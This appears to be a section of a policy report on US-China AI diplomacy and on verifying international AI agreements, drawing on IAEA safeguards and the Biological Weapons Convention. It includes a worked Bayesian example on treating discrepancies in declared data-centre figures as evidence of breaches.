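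American officials speak more independently of each other than Chinese officials, who often repeat one approved line, but each American statement is evidence mostly about the person who made it. Ranking speakers by authority works fairly well for Beijing but less well for Washington, because the president contradicts himself. Domino Theory reported that the United States joined China in signing the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting shortly before the September talks. Trump then came out against global AI rules in November. These positions could be compatible, since principles aren't rules, but an analyst in Beijing would struggle to predict the next American position from either.

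Elections make Washington's intentions even harder to infer. Trump arrived in Shenzhen after the Republicans had lost control of Congress, and the Senate's leading Democrat, Charles Schumer, called the three-way summit a "betrayal". The new Congress might be keener than Trump to regulate AI companies but less keen on any agreement with Xi. A Chinese analyst who assumed that "the safety side" in Washington was also the side most willing to deal with Beijing could easily be wrong.

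Some American commitments outlast the president who made them. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren studied began in 1998 and have continued through several changes of party in the White House, though Beijing canceled a round in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Those talks are narrow and mostly of interest to naval officers. The AI dialogue depends heavily on two presidents and a Treasury Secretary, which makes it more like the Geneva talks than the maritime ones.

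There is perhaps a 55 percent chance that the two governments will publish working rules for the incident channel by the end of 2027. Both have announced the channel, and they would give up little by publishing the rules. The chance that the United States will ratify a binding AI treaty with China by then is probably below 5 percent, because two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. A bipartisan law on testing or incident reporting would give a reader in Beijing better evidence of lasting American intentions than anything Trump or Bessent says in Miami.

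## How document analysis can support verification and trust

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. It has no published threshold for when it must be used, so neither government could yet prove that the other had failed to use it. An agreement with firmer duties would need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of whether each party complies. Official documents could supply part of that evidence, but only if someone checks them against other sources.

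### Breaches that leave a paper trail

An AI agreement might limit how much computing power developers use to train a model, require tests before release, or oblige governments to report serious incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the limit on computing power as a compute threshold. The parties choose an amount of computing, measured in total operations or processing speed, above which a violation becomes possible, and then verify everything above it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of required testing. Developers would test how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and could release it widely only after bringing any unacceptable risk under control.

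Some breaches of such rules would probably show up in documents, and others might not.

| Duty | Breach | Possible trace in documents | Why there might be none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | A company trains a larger model than the agreement allows | Power contracts, building permits, chip orders, a technical paper about the model | The military owns the data center and keeps its suppliers' records secret |
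| Testing before release | A company skips a test or hides the result | A release date earlier than the test report | The company uses the model only inside its own laboratory |
| Incident reports | A government conceals an accident | News stories, court filings, a sudden software repair | Only a few employees know about the accident |
| Limit on research | Scientists continue banned work | Papers, conference programs, job advertisements | A small team publishes nothing |

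The last row is the most worrying because some AI research needs so few chips that no analyst would notice the order. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the technical ideas behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a party used its declared computing as it claims, and that it has no undeclared computing. Documents are better suited to the first task, because the reader has a claim to test. The second requires finding a data center that nobody has mentioned, but even a hidden data center takes other people to build. A government might hide one from satellites by putting it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and the one it hired would have employees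 and records. If the government built underground instead, it would have more contractors to choose from but would still need accomplices.

### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long compared what governments submit with other evidence. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The agency applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

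The process begins with declarations, the statements of fact that a party must submit so that others can check them. Combining the agency's own account in the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* with a study by a specialist in its methods, Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gives roughly these steps:

1. The state submits accounts of its nuclear material, advance notice of transfers and the designs of its facilities. For each facility, it lists the type, quantity, form and location of the material and any changes since the last report.
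2. Inspectors visit and take measurements, and the agency calculates whether all the declared material is still there.
3. Analysts gather open sources, such as government documents, plant operators' publications, scientific papers and commercial satellite images. Other states volunteer a very small amount of further information.
4. The analysts check whether the state's declarations agree with each other and with everything else.
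5. The agency asks the state about any inconsistency and follows up if necessary, for example with a visit.
6. About once a year, the agency reaches a conclusion about whether the state has met its obligations.

The third step relies on a database called the Open Source Information System. As Krawec describes it, a program searches the web for keywords connected with nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item with the country, the facility, the publisher and the relevant stage of nuclear fuel production, and predicts how useful the item will be. An analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards the item and corrects the tags. This takes each analyst only five minutes to an hour a day and produces a record that colleagues can search years later.

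Open sources are most useful for checking whether a state's declaration is complete. Inspectors at a declared plant can weigh the uranium to confirm the state's figures, but they learn little there about a plant the state left off the list. If a scientific paper comes from an institute that is also missing from the list, the agency can ask the state about it. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency now uses machine learning on satellite images and publications to look for such omissions.

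Krawec thinks AI researchers could build a similar public database quickly, because they would not need permission from any government or company. She is less hopeful about a counterpart to the nuclear inventory, in which companies would list every chip, server and cooling system in a data center, because no international body has the power to demand one. She rated the tools by how easily people could set them up, and the ranking might be reversed if she had rated them by how many breaches each would catch. Open sources are valuable to the nuclear agency because it can compare them with a compulsory inventory and its own measurements, and a public AI database would at first have neither.

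AI inspectors would also be less able than nuclear inspectors to detect violations by checking inventories. Missing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but training a forbidden model doesn't use up chips, so counting them wouldn't reveal it.

### Reports that few governments read

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its germ weapons program. The convention has no inspectors and no international organization to run it. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 2022, they agreed to enlarge the convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva from three staff to four.

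To file a report, a national official gathers information from ministries, laboratories and companies and fills in up to six forms. These cover laboratories and biological defense programs, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine factories. The official can also tick "nothing to declare" on a cover sheet. The report covers the previous calendar year and is due by April 15, although the BWC Implementation Support Unit accepts late reports, according to its *How to submit*. The unit then posts the report on a website, where the state can open it to everyone or restrict it to other governments.

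The number of reports has risen steeply. The figures below come from a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) for a UN conference, and from an August 2025 briefing to delegates by the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reports filed in 2024 | 113, a record at the time |
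| Reports filed in 2025 by September 12 | 108, from 189 member states (57%) |
| Reports filed by the April deadline | 67 in 2025, up from 39 in 2020 |
| Members that had never filed | 35 in August 2025, down from 62 in 2020 |
| Reports restricted to governments in 2025 | 65% |

Far fewer officials read the reports than write them. At a workshop in late 2024, Feakes's unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle the treaty and whose job includes dealing with the reports. When asked how often they looked at other countries' reports, 29 percent said never, 30 percent hardly ever, 34 percent sometimes and only 7 percent regularly. Intelligence agencies may read the reports more carefully.

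Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) about why states' reports under the Biological Weapons Convention get little analysis. The treaty's support unit has neither the money nor the mandate to analyze the reports, so it mostly counts them. States may write in any of six languages, and nobody produces official translations, which would cost about $1 million a year, close to half the treaty's budget. The unit's website now offers automatic translation, but some interviewees worried that a small error could make a country look as if it were breaking the treaty. There is also no routine procedure for asking a government about a gap in its report. Outside researchers can't analyze most of the reports either, because only 31 of the 104 that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023 were public.

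Many interviewees feared that states left things out of their reports, deliberately or not. A government with a hidden program could file on time every year, so punctual filing is poor evidence of compliance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China has submitted a report every year since 1989. This record is relevant to an AI agreement because it shows that Beijing can meet a routine obligation for decades, but it doesn't show that the reports are complete. Feakes reminded delegates that states had not designed the reports to judge compliance and that the reports are not a substitute for verification.

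Preparing the reports can also teach a government about its own country, a use that their designers did not emphasize. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had learned about their own country's laboratories by collecting the information. Similarly, a ministry that had to declare its country's largest data centers would first have to find out where they were, which the government would also need to know to enforce a limit on them.

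Delegates have spent four years trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). By the second day of their August 2026 session, they had agreed on about 90 percent of a draft report but still disagreed over how to handle proposals for new forms, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Their last scheduled session begins on December 7. The United States has separately invited countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help verify the treaty, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Software could read every report in every language, so the reports would no longer be neglected, but it would not help find a laboratory that no government had mentioned.

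### What proposals for AI leave to documents

People who design verification for AI mostly want to measure what chips do. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips have done;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
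- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with employees;
- the parties' own intelligence agencies.

The last three could begin fairly soon. The first three need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until that research is done.

One list of 15 supplementary verification methods includes documents, along with satellite images and security cameras. Each method is either too narrow to be sufficient alone or too easy to evade. An auditor could check whether a company's cash flows add up, or ask why an AI developer reported spending a billion dollars on weather simulations. The company might have forged its accounts, but a forgery is harder to sustain when any bookkeeper can report it and collect a reward.

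Scher ranks 28 ways of verifying a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is to make companies keep meeting notes, code changes and records of their computing, and hand over whatever inspectors ask for. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than auditors in their offices, but that it would give weaker evidence. A ledger with cryptographic signatures would make it harder for a company to rewrite old records, although the company could still leave things out from the start. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly certify that no banned research is under way. This is cheap, but he concedes that it would not work against a highly competent adversary.

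Scher sees open sources as useful against people who break the rules without hiding it, such as scientists who publish forbidden work because they disagree with the ban. He would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence to find a secret state project.

Several proposals from 2026 concentrate on the hardware:

- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centers by video and asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips, to prove that they still have them.
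- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would monitor the connection through which a data center exchanges information with the outside world.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits by inspectors as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving inspectors physical access to data centers can often make up for verification technology that nobody has built yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, is more optimistic about the technology. One of its schemes would combine special-purpose hardware in each side's data centers with a facility that both sides have checked, where computers could test claims about a model without exposing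 its secrets. The report estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Documents matter more to these schemes than their place on the lists suggests, because a sensor reading or an interview is most useful when there is a claim to compare it with. An inspector who wants to check a random chip needs a list of who owns which chips. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a central body would receive the parties' declarations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. The treaty would also protect anyone who reported a falsified declaration. An engineer who suspects that her employer is doing something dangerous may not be sure that it is illegal, but if the employer has declared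 20,000 chips and she can count 30,000, she has a specific discrepancy to report.

### What one discrepancy is worth

Suppose two countries together declare 1,000 data centers each year, and 5 percent of the centers are breaking the rules. Analysts compare each declaration with power bills, suppliers' records and published research. They find a discrepancy for 60 percent of the centers that are breaking the rules. They also find one for 10 percent of the honest centers, because people make typing errors and count things differently.

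| | Breach | Honest | Total | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Clean file | 20 | 855 | 875 | about 2% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

These figures follow from Bayes' rule. A discrepancy makes a breach almost five times as likely, but three out of four discrepancies are still innocent, so a government that treated each one as proof of cheating would make mostly false accusations. A clean file lowers the chance of a breach from 5 percent to about 2 percent, but 20 of the 50 breaches are in clean files.

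The discrepancies are much more useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose inspectors can visit 125 sites and will find four out of five breaches at the sites they visit. They can expect to find 5 breaches if they choose sites at random, compared with 24 if they visit the 125 sites with discrepancies. Documents can't replace inspections, though, because without a visit nobody knows which 30 of the 125 discrepancies are real.

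If inspectors visited only the sites with discrepancies in their files, cheaters would have a strong reason to keep their files consistent. It therefore seems better to reserve 25 of the visits for sites chosen at random from those without discrepancies. Inspectors would then find about 20 breaches instead of 24, but no site could count on being left alone.

The 60 percent figure is high for a government that is trying hard to hide something. If its breaches produced a discrepancy only 15 percent of the time, finding a discrepancy would raise the estimated chance of a breach from 5 percent to about 7, and a clean file would leave it at nearly 5, so the analysts would learn almost nothing either way. Document checks are likely to work best on careless companies and worst on secret state projects.

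Negotiators can do more about the 10 percent rate of honest discrepancies. If both sides counted chips in the same way and used the same reporting year, that rate might fall to 2 percent. A discrepancy would then mean a 61 percent chance of a breach, even though cheating would be no easier to detect. Much of the value of a well-drafted agreement would come from removing innocent errors.

### Clauses that make a text checkable

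The most basic clause defines terms in Chinese and English, and the two versions bind both parties equally. Delegates to the biological weapons talks were reminded why definitions matter in August 2026, when they reread an old request for information "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events reports that they compared the six official versions and found that only the English one was ambiguous. People who had attended the original conferences remembered the intended meaning, so the matter was soon settled. A disagreement over whether *anquan* meant safety or security would be much harder to resolve, because each government might prefer its own reading.

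Numbers translate more reliably than words. American and Chinese officials have already used the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, but they would still have to agree on which operations count, such as those used in failed trial runs or in improving a finished model.

Other clauses could oblige each party to publish things that the other can compare with its conduct.

| Clause | What the other party could check |
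|---|---|
| Publish the domestic rules that carry out the agreement by a fixed date | Whether companies have a legal duty, and who enforces it |
| Publish the budget and staff numbers of the testing body | Whether it could really have done the tests it reports |
| Report incidents on a common form with agreed grades | Whether any incident in the news is missing |
| Answer questions about discrepancies by a deadline | Whether the answers fit the other evidence |

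Published rules would be much better evidence than a readout of talks between two presidents, because a company can't obey the presidents' understanding until an official turns it into an instruction. Budgets are harder to fake than policy statements, though they are better evidence of a government's ability to test models than of its willingness to act on the results.

If the two governments agreed on how to grade AI incidents, they would have the shared vocabulary that they now lack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides could set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. He recommended named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a system was easily achievable but questioned whether officials would use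 it effectively. If the two governments reported small incidents to each other every few months, each would learn how the other grades them before a large one occurred.

Reviewing discrepancies jointly would probably build the most trust, but the biological weapons treaty has no regular process for doing so. In Feakes's poll, 77 percent of the officials saw value in discussing the reports together. Experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues wanted questions about the reports to be friendly requests for context, because states might stop filing if they felt audited. For AI, a review might start with a written question, followed by a meeting of specialists and, if the answer didn't satisfy them, a visit. The visit matters because a plausible explanation can be false, as the Soviet story about tainted meat was.

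Both sides would also use these meetings to gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks would show Washington where Chinese AI was going and what its successes and failures were. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking how Americans could exploit China's vulnerabilities if they had shut themselves out of understanding them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to disclose as little as possible. Limiting the review to discrepancies in the declared figures would reduce this fear but not remove it.

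### Duties to publish

Some of the text a verifier would want may exist before any treaty does. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and has protected whistleblowers. A similar New York law with a 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a trade publication.

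These laws would give Beijing better evidence than speeches. If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before releasing a model, a reader can look for the result when the model comes out. The promise also doesn't depend on who is president, though Congress could override the state laws. The incident reports are less useful to outsiders because companies send them to state officials, who keep individual reports confidential under the California law. A treaty could require the federal government to give Beijing a summary of incidents above an agreed grade.

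Chinese analysts already have more to read than American analysts do, and American laws alone would widen that gap. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle narrow the gap by leading both to disclose the same kinds of facts.

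The compact has no text yet, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding one unlikely. The biological weapons reports show that countries may not file disclosures that are only politically binding. Members have never settled whether they are obliged to file, and 2021 was the first year in which more than half of them did, 34 years after the exchange began. A voluntary compact would be more useful if it included a common form, a deadline and a paid staff to read the reports. The staff might be the hardest part to get, since governments are more willing to announce transparency measures than to fund them.

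### Governments that know they are being read

Officials who know a rival is studying their documents can write them to mislead. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for a nuclear safeguards conference, warns that planted falsehoods could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific papers. An AI ministry could publish a large budget for a testing center that barely exists, or have a laboratory describe a forbidden training run as medical research.

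Writing one false document is easier than making it agree with the records of the power company, the builder, the chip supplier and the tax office, and everyone who helps is a possible whistleblower. Analysts should therefore ask how many separate people would have had to lie, and give little weight to a set of documents that all come from one office. This check is weaker against a state that can also give orders to the power company and the builder, and either government could classify a military project instead of falsifying its records.

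Hiding some of the analysts' comparisons from the other side would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some details of a verification system, so that both parties can trust it, and keeping others secret, so that cheaters can't prepare for every check. The agreement could list the documents that both sides will compare every year, and each government could secretly check other documents. But a government that catches a breach by a secret method may be unable to prove it to anyone else without revealing the method.

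Governments could also respond by publishing less. Most biological weapons reports are already closed to the public. When publication is voluntary, a reader can't easily tell whether a government has stopped because it is hiding something or because an official retired. If an agreement requires a document every year, a missing document is a breach. Even when publication is voluntary, a halt is sometimes revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret.

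Honest governments also have good reasons for secrecy, since a public list of data centers and their equipment would help thieves and saboteurs. Krawec proposes that companies send hardware inventories in confidence to the verifying body, as states do with their nuclear declarations. Inspectors would then get more detail, but independent researchers could no longer catch errors the inspectors missed. As a compromise for the biological weapons reports, some of the delegations that Shearer and colleagues interviewed suggested that states restrict the sensitive passages and publish the rest.

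American export controls may be the worst obstacle to an honest declaration about AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends its inspections partly because they would help Washington enforce those controls, and presents them as practice for a wider agreement. Beijing might see the help with enforcement as a reason to refuse, since a full inventory of Chinese data centers would show American officials which banned chips had reached China and perhaps how they got there. Negotiators would probably have to decide what happens to those chips before they could expect a truthful list of them.
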